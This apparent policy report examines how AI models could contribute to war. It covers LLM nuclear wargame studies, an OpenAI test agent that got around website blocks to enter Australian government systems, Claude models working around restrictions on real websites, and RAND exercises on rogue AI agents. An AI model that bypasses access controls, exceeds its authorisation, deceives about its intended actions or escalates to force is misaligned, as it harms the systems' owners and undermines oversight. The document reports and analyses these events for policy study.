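Crisis simulations test whether models back down or use force. In an early one, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated to more aggressive actions, suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear attacks.

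Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tried to find out what makes a model choose war. He told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, that it led a nuclear-armed power, and asked whether it would order a military operation within a month, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). The five scenarios included a landing on a self-governing island and an air campaign to protect civilians. In each scenario, he varied seven facts, such as the chance of victory and the expected number of deaths, between two values. He ran each of the 128 resulting combinations 100 times per scenario, for 64,000 answers in all.

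The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Strong public support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 23. Heavy civilian deaths in the invaded country lowered it less than any other cost did. Four other American models mostly responded to the same factors, although their average scores ranged from 2 to 39. An adviser like this would be most dangerous to a popular and confident government, which most needs someone to point out the costs.

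The best-known simulation is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 nuclear crises. Each model led one of two invented superpowers, which loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

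In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, which targets the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side lowered its level of force only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games that it knew would end on a particular turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Payne suspects that its training to be helpful and harmless had taught it restraint, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He could not prove this from outside the company, or fully separate the effect of the deadlines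 from the effect of the scenarios in which they appeared.

The game's accidents bear most directly on blame. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum. Gemini launched the only deliberate all-out attack. Models sometimes treated their own accident as useful cover for a deliberate threat. A real state that announces a genuine accident also has trouble being believed, because its opponent has heard or used that excuse before.

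The game's rules partly explain the high rate of nuclear use. A side gained territory by choosing a more aggressive action than its opponent, and enough territory won the game. Conceding therefore put a side at an immediate disadvantage, and destroying a city had no consequences for the models outside the game. The briefing for one leader also described a high tolerance for risk. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

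Jensen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, which uses single questions instead of long games, produced much less nuclear violence. Eight American and Chinese models answered questions based on 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose a nuclear threat or attack between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of those choices were threats. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points.

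Changing which country the model advised mattered more. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This is almost the reverse of the 2025 benchmark, in which models urged force most often on the United States and Britain. The results do not contradict each other, because these models are newer and the questions are about nuclear weapons. But they show that models do not have the same national bias in all their advice. Jensen and colleagues also note that some differences may be sensible. Pakistan, for instance, openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

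The language a model reasons in can matter as much as the country it advises. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models play a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to reason in Japanese reduced launches even when the rest of the instructions were in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may be responsible. Models from OpenAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek launched in nearly every run, whatever the language, so being built in France or China did not prevent launches.

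None of these tests shows that a model's country of origin determines how warlike it is. Rivera, Payne and *The Prompt War* tested only American companies' models, so they could not compare countries. Where comparisons are possible, models from the same country, or even the same company, can differ greatly in how warlike they are.

| Test | Models compared | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, both from Meta | The smaller model chose force at a 26% higher rate |
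| Chupilkin, 2025 | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI | Average willingness to invade was 35 and 2 out of 100 |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | GLM and ERNIE, both Chinese | Chose nuclear options 23% and 8% of the time |
| Touchent, 2026 | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both American | Launched 100% and 0% of the time in English when already winning |

### From a biased model to a war

An AI model built to national specifications might contribute to a war by giving leaders biased advice, by attacking another country because of hostility it learned in training, or by causing harm that foreigners blame on its home state. The evidence for these three possibilities is very uneven.

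There is good evidence that models give biased advice, but almost none that leaders follow it. The military analyst Peter W. Singer, in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), argues that simulations like Payne's describe a situation that no government would allow, because leaders trust their own judgement and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of such decisions, and a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decision-making. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, both sides used AI to find targets, but Singer knows of no evidence that it influenced the decision to fight.

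This argument convincingly answers the fear that a model will decide on war, but it is less convincing about the information that leaders receive. Officials may use AI to summarise intelligence or draft a list of options, so even a president who has never used a chatbot could be choosing from that list. An AI-written report on a Chinese ship caused this kind of trouble in 2026 (discussed in a later section). Singer accepts much of this. He notes that AI-made images have already misled heads of state, and that leaders with only minutes to decide tend to settle on the first idea they hear.

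Inconsistent advice could be as harmful as biased advice. In the 2026 benchmark, models answered only 43% of the escalation questions the same way in all five attempts. In about a quarter of cases, they recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who wanted a war could keep asking until the model recommended one, then present the answer as impartial analysis.

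In Fearon's account of war, biased advice would be most dangerous if it made two governments overconfident at once, for example if each side's model put that side's chance of winning at 70%. Nobody has tested whether models would do this. Chupilkin gave his models the odds of victory instead of asking for them, and Bladon and Bent asked who was in the right, not who would win. A Chinese model that judges China to be justified might still estimate China's military chances accurately.

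The idea that a model would attack a foreign country out of learned hostility is conjecture. No study cited here shows a model starting an attack because of the values its makers gave it. Qwen's preference for China appeared in answers to multiple-choice questions, and Martorell and colleagues found American models no more protective of the United States than Chinese models were. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the competing teams feel the enmity, and a team can hate its rival without building a hostile AI. A government could order a company to train a model for sabotage, but the people giving that order would have chosen the attack.

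Foreigners may blame a model's home state for what the model did if they believe the state was behind it, even if the model was not hostile and gave no biased advice. The Chinese reaction to AlphaGo is evidence that military researchers associate a private company's achievements with its government. But blaming that government for an attack would be a much larger step, and going to war over it would be larger still.

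National rules for AI models could make it easier to believe that a government was behind an attack carried out with one. If a Chinese company's model damaged a foreign power station, the victim could point out that Chinese law requires the company to uphold certain values. If the model were American, the victim could point to Pentagon contracts. Neither fact would show that anyone had ordered the attack, though an angry public might not care. A rule about what a chatbot may write gives officials no control over what a customer does with it.

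A government could try to reassure others by using the same tools. Patell and Guest propose, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that an AI follows. Bladon and Bent's results suggest that this might not satisfy foreigners, because if post-training can turn a neutral model into one that strongly favours China, it could also remove a promise of restraint. Patell and Guest make a similar point about governments, whose leaders and aims change. A rival might accept that the published rules were genuine and still expect someone to rewrite them once the AI was powerful enough to make that worthwhile.

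## The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government system, 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing entered part of an Australian government system without permission. Reuters (2026) described it in *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australian ministers blamed the company and did not accuse the United States. The case shows how a government behaves when it believes a foreign AI acted without orders.

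### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent ran on an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. It reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. The agent then turned to a website where Services Australia publishes figures on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the website blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks. This happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Canberra.

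The agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The health data it obtained contained only totals, with no individual patient records. Most of these assurances rest on OpenAI's own records, although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network (*Press conference*, 2026).

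Some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the website and found that it may have let any visitor reach the data without logging in. Documents released later make this less likely. OpenAI had reported a security vulnerability, and Services Australia staff confirmed on 15 September that one existed.

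The number of other government websites involved is less clear. Albanese warned that the agent might have affected three more. The next day Richard Marles, the acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, said it had used those three only as any member of the public could, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Marles was probably too reassuring. One of the three was the Institute of Health and Welfare, and Martin reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found public traces of agents probing it with attack techniques in May and June, and linked those agents to OpenAI. By October, OpenAI had told Australia about a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

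### Ninety-seven days from entry to disclosure

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI does not know what its agent has done | 18 June – 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI investigates but does not tell Australia | 11 August – 10 September | 30 |
| Services Australia has the notice, but the prime minister's office does not | 10–19 September | 9 |
| The prime minister's office knows, but the public does not | 19–23 September | 4 |

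OpenAI discovered the episode while searching billions of past test and training runs. It says it wanted to finish investigating before contacting the agencies, and now accepts that it should have shared its early findings. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.

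The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security service, on 15 September. It did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman had not mentioned the matter.

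Australia's systems never detected the entry, and more than half of the delay passed before OpenAI learned of it. A legal reporting deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, could have shortened only the 30 days that followed.

Albanese announced the breach on 23 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. The UN Security Council had met that day to discuss AI and international security. Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed ambassadors on the risks, as did the heads of Anthropic and Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026). The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026) reports that Albanese urged the General Assembly a day later to put differences aside and deal with AI collectively.

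### Australia's response

Albanese told reporters he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Altman. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. Investigators, with help from the Signals Directorate, began examining which systems the agent had reached and why the government had not noticed. A taskforce considered whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, and ministers raised the possibility of involving the federal police. Marles called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government also told departments to urgently check the security of outdated computer systems.

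OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, which Altman had declined to attend. Kwon promised to notify victims immediately, even with partial information, and said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He also supported mandatory reporting. According to Bot Mutiny, the review costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day.

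The government's own inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not suit an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy and strategy. In a more serious case, relying on procedures for malicious attacks could distort attribution, because staff who follow them may start by looking for an enemy.

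On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. These included considering a deadline for AI companies to report safety incidents, and exploring a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. Albanese also promised a new regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the Medicare incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting the recommendations created no new reporting duty.

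The Australian documents and press reports cited here quote no US official on the breach. American politicians were more concerned with a domestic break-in, at Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley gave Altman until 1 October to answer questions about it, according to TechSpot. TechSpot also reports that the US and China had discussed a system for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. The two governments had not made clear how it would work.

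### Hugging Face and Anthropic

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, a month after the Australian incident but before anyone knew about it. The discovery of the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to search its records, so the company might never have contacted Australia if that break-in had not happened.

At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". Three days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact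 minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police marked the tip as spam and called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic was therefore about as slow as OpenAI in at least one case. All the victims named in these two incidents were American, so no foreign government had to decide whether Washington was responsible.

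### Whose act was it in international law?

An AI agent has no legal standing, so legal responsibility depends on who was using it. The usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these rules, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army, and of bodies that exercise official powers on its behalf. It is normally responsible for the conduct of private actors only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopted their conduct as its own.

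The International Court of Justice interpreted state control strictly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court still refused to treat the contras' abuses as American acts, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. OpenAI's test is much further from state control. The company chose the task and ran the model, and no evidence suggests that any official knew about the test. OpenAI's Pentagon contract would matter only if the government had directed this operation.

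A government can also become responsible for a private act by adopting it afterwards. Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, apparently on their own initiative. The International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities decided to continue it. The US government did not endorse or continue the OpenAI agent's entry into the Australian system in 2026.

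The result would be different if a US intelligence agency had been running the agent. States are legally responsible for what their officials do, even when those officials exceed their orders, and lawyers would probably apply the same rule to software that officials deploy, so a malfunction would be a poor legal defence. But reading unpublished health statistics would still look like ordinary espionage, which international law does not clearly prohibit in peacetime.

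A state may be at fault for failing to stop a private group even if it is not responsible for what the group did. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. The duty to act covers harm that a government knows about and could reasonably prevent. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 extends this duty to cyber operations with serious consequences, although the United States has been reluctant to accept it as binding for cyber operations.

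The United States has a good defence under that standard for the June 2026 incident. The harm was small, and even OpenAI did not know what its agent was doing. A repeat would be harder to excuse as unforeseeable, because officials have now seen agents from two American companies enter or misuse other people's systems.

The threshold for war is much higher. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to defend itself by force "if an armed attack occurs", and in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force. Most lawyers would count a cyber operation as an armed attack if its effects resembled those of a bombing, with people dead or buildings destroyed, but copying statistics falls far short of that.

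It is less clear whether an accident can count as an armed attack. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that this depends on an operation's scale and effects, regardless of intention. The International Court seemed to take a different view in the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), which arose after the United States destroyed Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf. The court rejected the American claim of self-defence, noting a lack of evidence that some of the earlier attacks had been aimed at the United States. It also required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible, and found the evidence insufficient.

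Some governments, including those of the United States and Australia, claim a right to use force against private attackers abroad if the host state is unwilling or unable to stop them. Other governments reject this. A victim state could use the argument to justify force against a company's data centre without showing that the company's government had ordered the attack. However, the argument would be weak if the company had already switched the agent off, because force must be necessary to stop an attack and not merely a punishment for one.

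### Changing one fact at a time

If the agent had been researching Chinese health spending, the law would have been the same, but Chinese officials would have had to consider whether the test was a cover story. Australian ministers had little reason to suspect a covert operation, because Australia is an American ally that shares intelligence with Washington. The timing could also have been awkward, since the news from Australia broke during President Xi's state visit to Washington, as Cory Alpert points out in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026).

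Even so, rivals constantly spy on each other without going to war, and a leak of health statistics would probably have led to a protest or to sanctions on OpenAI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, attributed the Australian breach to an OpenAI agent, repeated Marles's assurance that the impact was minor, and did not suggest that the US government was involved. This is only slight evidence of how China would treat a breach of its own systems.

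An agent looking for electricity figures could cause a different kind of harm if it got into a power grid's control system, changed a setting and cut off power to hospitals. If enough people died, the affected state could argue that it had suffered an armed attack, and its leaders would have to respond before engineers knew what had failed. Australia would probably still accept that the outage was an accident, because it could get help from both OpenAI and the US government. But an apology from OpenAI would probably not be enough, and the US government could not leave the matter to the company.

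If OpenAI had said nothing, the immediate effect would have been small. Australia had not noticed the entry, so there would have been no dispute unless someone like Transluce had uncovered it. Silence is more dangerous when the victim can already see the damage. Officials would see an intrusion from American computers and have to guess who was behind it, as players did in a RAND exercise (discussed in the next section). A company's admission is more believable than a government's denial because admitting fault invites lawsuits and new laws. But a suspicious rival might reject even a true confession, since an intelligence agency could ask a company to take the blame.

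A long delay would do the most harm if the victim found the intrusion first, during a crisis. Suppose Chinese officials had discovered an American agent in a government network in June, during a confrontation over Taiwan. OpenAI's explanation would have arrived in September. Until then, the officials would have had to consider that the agent might be preparing an attack, because military hackers also explore a network before they damage it. The choice of a health statistics website might have reassured them, since it would be an odd place to start, but leaders who already expect an attack tend to read ambiguous signs as confirmation.

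The choice of target matters most. An innocent explanation would be harder to believe if the victim were a rival state, the company stayed silent or the intrusion happened during a crisis, but the intrusion itself would still be too trivial to fight over. A deadly blackout would give leaders a reason to use force and very little time to find out what had happened. It would still be unlikely to cause a war between allies, so the most dangerous combination is a damaged power grid in a rival state. Silence or delay from OpenAI could then be disastrous, and the company might be unable to avoid it. OpenAI would presumably search harder after a blackout than it did after the intrusion into a statistics website, but it would still have to find one agent's actions among billions of runs. In 2026, it took 54 days to learn of the intrusion.

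## The RAND exercise in which officials had to guess who attacked

Australian ministers learned whose agent had entered their system because OpenAI told them. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, players faced a far deadlier attack, and no one admitted responsibility for it. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October.

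Each run took two hours and had room for ten to sixteen players, who did no preparation. They played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, with a facilitator as national security adviser. Fifty people took part in all, seventeen of them current or former government officials. Eleven of those officials played in the fourth run, so most players in the first three were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

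In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through networks around the world and started taking over factories, for no known reason.

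### What players wanted to do about each suspect

All four groups discussed who was most likely to have attacked, and their advice depended on the answer.

| Suspect | Response players favoured | China's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
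| Rogue AI | Lock down networks at once to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

A government can hardly rush forces to the Taiwan Strait and ask Beijing to help lock down networks in the same week. A wrong guess would do harm either way. If the United States mobilised against China when a rogue AI was responsible, it would alienate a country whose help it badly needed while the agents kept spreading. If it shared its network defences with China when China was responsible, it would be helping the attacker.

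Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Most of these steps would be safe, but Chinese officials who saw the US military protecting its command systems might suspect it was preparing to fight.

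The players also worried about a second attack, and said that not knowing whether one was coming would push them towards more aggressive action. This is dangerous because fear of another attack is a reason to act quickly, before officials have resolved their doubts about who carried out the first.

Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each response, or what each group finally recommended in the first turn. The exercise therefore shows what officials might want to do if they believed China was responsible, but not how readily they would believe it.

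### What they found missing

Players wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, so they could learn whose it was and whether the attack was deliberate. They also doubted that the government could switch off dangerous machines without switching off everything else. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and get help from many companies, some of them foreign.

Once the agents had spread, players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary communications. Nobody had a good way to fight back. Players' suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

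The players also wanted but lacked plans to deter hostile states from exploiting the chaos, and they could not agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy robots. All four groups said that a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would help against a rogue AI. The channel might be even more useful before anyone knew who was responsible, because China could report attacks on its own systems. Those reports might be a cover story, but American officials could check some of them with companies that operate in both countries.

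### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators usually begin with technical traces. According to SWP's *Attribution* (2021), a study from a German foreign policy institute, they collect network records and fragments of malicious software from the affected computers and compare them with those from earlier attacks. A match suggests a suspect but does not prove guilt, because hacker groups reuse one another's software and can plant false clues, such as a misleading language setting.

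Investigators then add other evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how American investigators trace the servers that controlled the attack, consider why somebody would choose that victim, and test competing explanations against government and company analysis. Intelligence agencies may also have intercepted messages that private firms cannot see. According to an analysis for the Hoover Institution, identifying the machine that launched an attack may give clues to its operator, and the operator may lead investigators to the organisation behind the attack.

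Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from how an attack worked to who was behind it and why. A small power cut, for example, could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident by hackers who were only exploring the network. In the final step, each government makes its own political judgement about when the evidence is good enough to act on.

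American investigators usually state how confident they are. High confidence means they see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but other explanations remain possible. Low confidence means the evidence has significant gaps. In the RAND scenario, careful investigators could have wrongly blamed China with moderate confidence.

Attributing a cyberattack takes time. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which draws on a European database of cyberattacks, shows that most public accusations come within four months of an attack's start, but some take 50 months or more. Governments tend to be slower to accuse than security companies. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) gives 10 May 2022 as the date when Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence for an attack on satellite modems, which had happened 11 weeks earlier.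 Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Intelligence* recounts how the United States blamed Russia in April 2021 for breaching federal agencies through the software supplier SolarWinds. The breach had come to light about four months earlier. A program called WannaCry locked some 230,000 computers in May 2017. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea seven months later, and EU sanctions followed only in July 2020.

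Governments may know who attacked well before they say so, since they sometimes stay silent to protect their sources or wait for allies to agree. Published cases are also a skewed sample. *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* explains this by the political, commercial and legal limits on what governments and companies reveal. A deadly attack would attract far more investigators than a theft of data, and SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* (2024) suggests that the visible effects of sabotage can make it easier to attribute than espionage.

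Even so, the week in the RAND scenario would be a short time to identify an attacker, and early answers are the least reliable. After a 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, suspicion fell first on Islamic State and only later on Russia.

### What AI agents change

If an AI agent carried out an attack with nobody at the keyboard, tracing the machine may lead only to a hacked computer on which the agent was running. Motive also becomes a poor guide. Investigators normally ask who would gain from an attack, but a rogue agent may seek something that no government would take such a risk for, like the health statistics that OpenAI's agent was looking for in Australia.

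*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* contrasts this with a nuclear attack. Satellites can detect a missile launch and scientists can analyse the radioactive debris, so an attacker cannot expect to remain anonymous. Powerful AI might make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence.

That seems too pessimistic when the agent depends on a company's servers. *Who Owns This Agent?* stresses that the victim sees only what the agent did, but the company that supplies the model can check which account gave the instructions. If the attacker downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on stolen computers, no company would have such records.

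The RAND players treated China and a rogue AI as separate suspects, but an attack could involve both. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states have reasons to build agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own, and to deploy them before fully testing them. Such agents would probably specialise in attacking electricity, water and fuel supplies, because threatening these gives a state power over its rivals. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent.

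If a Chinese military AI agent escaped and attacked Los Angeles, the United States would need China's help to stop it and would also want compensation. An investigator could prove that the system was Chinese without finding anyone who ordered the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* describes this gap. A president who heard only that the system was Chinese might start mobilising for war.

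### Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese group

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers trying to spy on about 30 organisations with its Claude models. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blames a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The hackers had persuaded Claude that they were running legitimate security tests. They had to check its results because it sometimes exaggerated or invented findings.

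Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and made its accusation public in November. Its investigators could see more than any of the victims could, including that people had chosen the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to breaking into it. This is strong evidence that Claude had not gone rogue. With similar records, the RAND players could have learned whether their attack was deliberate.

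The evidence about nationality is much harder to assess, because Anthropic did not explain how it had connected the group to the Chinese state. The Congressional Research Service ranks companies' accusations below those of the US government, partly because companies usually lack classified intelligence. It adds that security firms usually publish supporting evidence and have generally avoided blaming states. Anthropic may have had good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping the hackers from learning how it had recognised them, but outsiders cannot check its claim.

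The accusation did not cause a military crisis, probably because governments are used to espionage. If the hackers had blacked out a city, an unexplained accusation from an American company would have been a poor basis for retaliation. Investigators would also have had many other suspects. By September 2026 Anthropic was listing 37 groups in a single report on misuse of AI.

### From a blackout to a war

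The writer Robert Wright described how a mistaken accusation could lead to war in NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, published in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. His scenario has four steps:

1. Criminals or terrorists use a powerful AI agent to black out part of the United States.
2. Influential Americans who favour a hard line on China blame Beijing, using circumstantial evidence.
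3. The president retaliates against Chinese power grids.
4. China responds, and the conflict escalates to missiles and bombs, possibly nuclear ones.

Wright does not expect this within a year or two, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify working to prevent it. He notes that Hugging Face did not know who had broken in until OpenAI told it. He also cites Stella Biderman, head of the AI research group EleutherAI, who told The Washington Post that a break-in by a Chinese model would have counted as cyberwarfare.

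Shashank Joshi, The Economist's Washington bureau chief, objected that the United States would be unlikely to blame China for such an attack, and that states usually limit their retaliation. Someone well known in AI policy told Wright privately that the government would not jump to a conclusion. Wright replied that this assumes honest, capable intelligence officials and a president who listens to them. He cited a Wall Street Journal report in which an official described Trump as in "revenge mode" while bombing Iran.

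The first step is harder than Wright implies. In 2024 SWP counted only nine publicly known malicious programs built specifically to attack industrial control systems, and successful destructive attacks were rarer still. Models as skilled at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview probably make such attacks easier. Commentators could easily take the second step, but it matters only if the president believes them.

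The fourth step is the weakest. The Congressional Research Service lists 44 cyber campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2024 that the US government attributed to foreign states, and the United States did not go to war over any of them. Both governments would also have good reason to stop after a few blackouts, because a war between nuclear powers would do them far more harm.

But many of those 44 campaigns involved spying or theft, so they are a poor guide to how a president would respond to deadly sabotage. Faced with 26 deaths, the RAND players considered going well beyond retaliation in kind. If China was responsible, they wanted to act first around Taiwan. A mistaken accusation would also make restraint harder for China, because its leaders would know they had not attacked and would see American retaliation as unprovoked aggression.

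Some invented numbers show how Wright's scenario can be improbable and still worth preventing. Suppose terrorists black out a city, and there is a 30% chance that the president blames China, a 30% chance that the president then retaliates, and a 10% chance that retaliation leads to war. The overall chance of war is 0.9%. Halving any of the three probabilities would halve the total, so better attribution would help even though escalation is the least likely step. However, the steps are probably connected, since a president who would retaliate on thin evidence may also be more willing to escalate.

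### The European exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large numbers of cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had the government's public backing and money. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

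The European players knew that criminals were responsible, and debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They also had to decide what to do about the developer. Acting against it would mean admitting that the government had failed to control a company it had promoted. A real government in that position might be slow to tell other countries what the company's model had done. If one of those countries then traced an attack to the model, it would have more reason to suspect the government than Australia had in 2026.

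Neither the American nor the European players could independently examine the AI involved. The Europeans had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. They wanted to agree in advance on what would count as a crisis, and to have international arrangements that could start working quickly. They also debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

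The differences between the two sets of exercises probably reflect their scripts more than any difference between Americans and Europeans. Each set involved about 50 people, too few to predict how governments would behave. The RAND researchers deliberately emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency. Players also learned the true culprit in the second turn whatever they had recommended in the first, so nobody had to deal with the consequences of a wrong guess.

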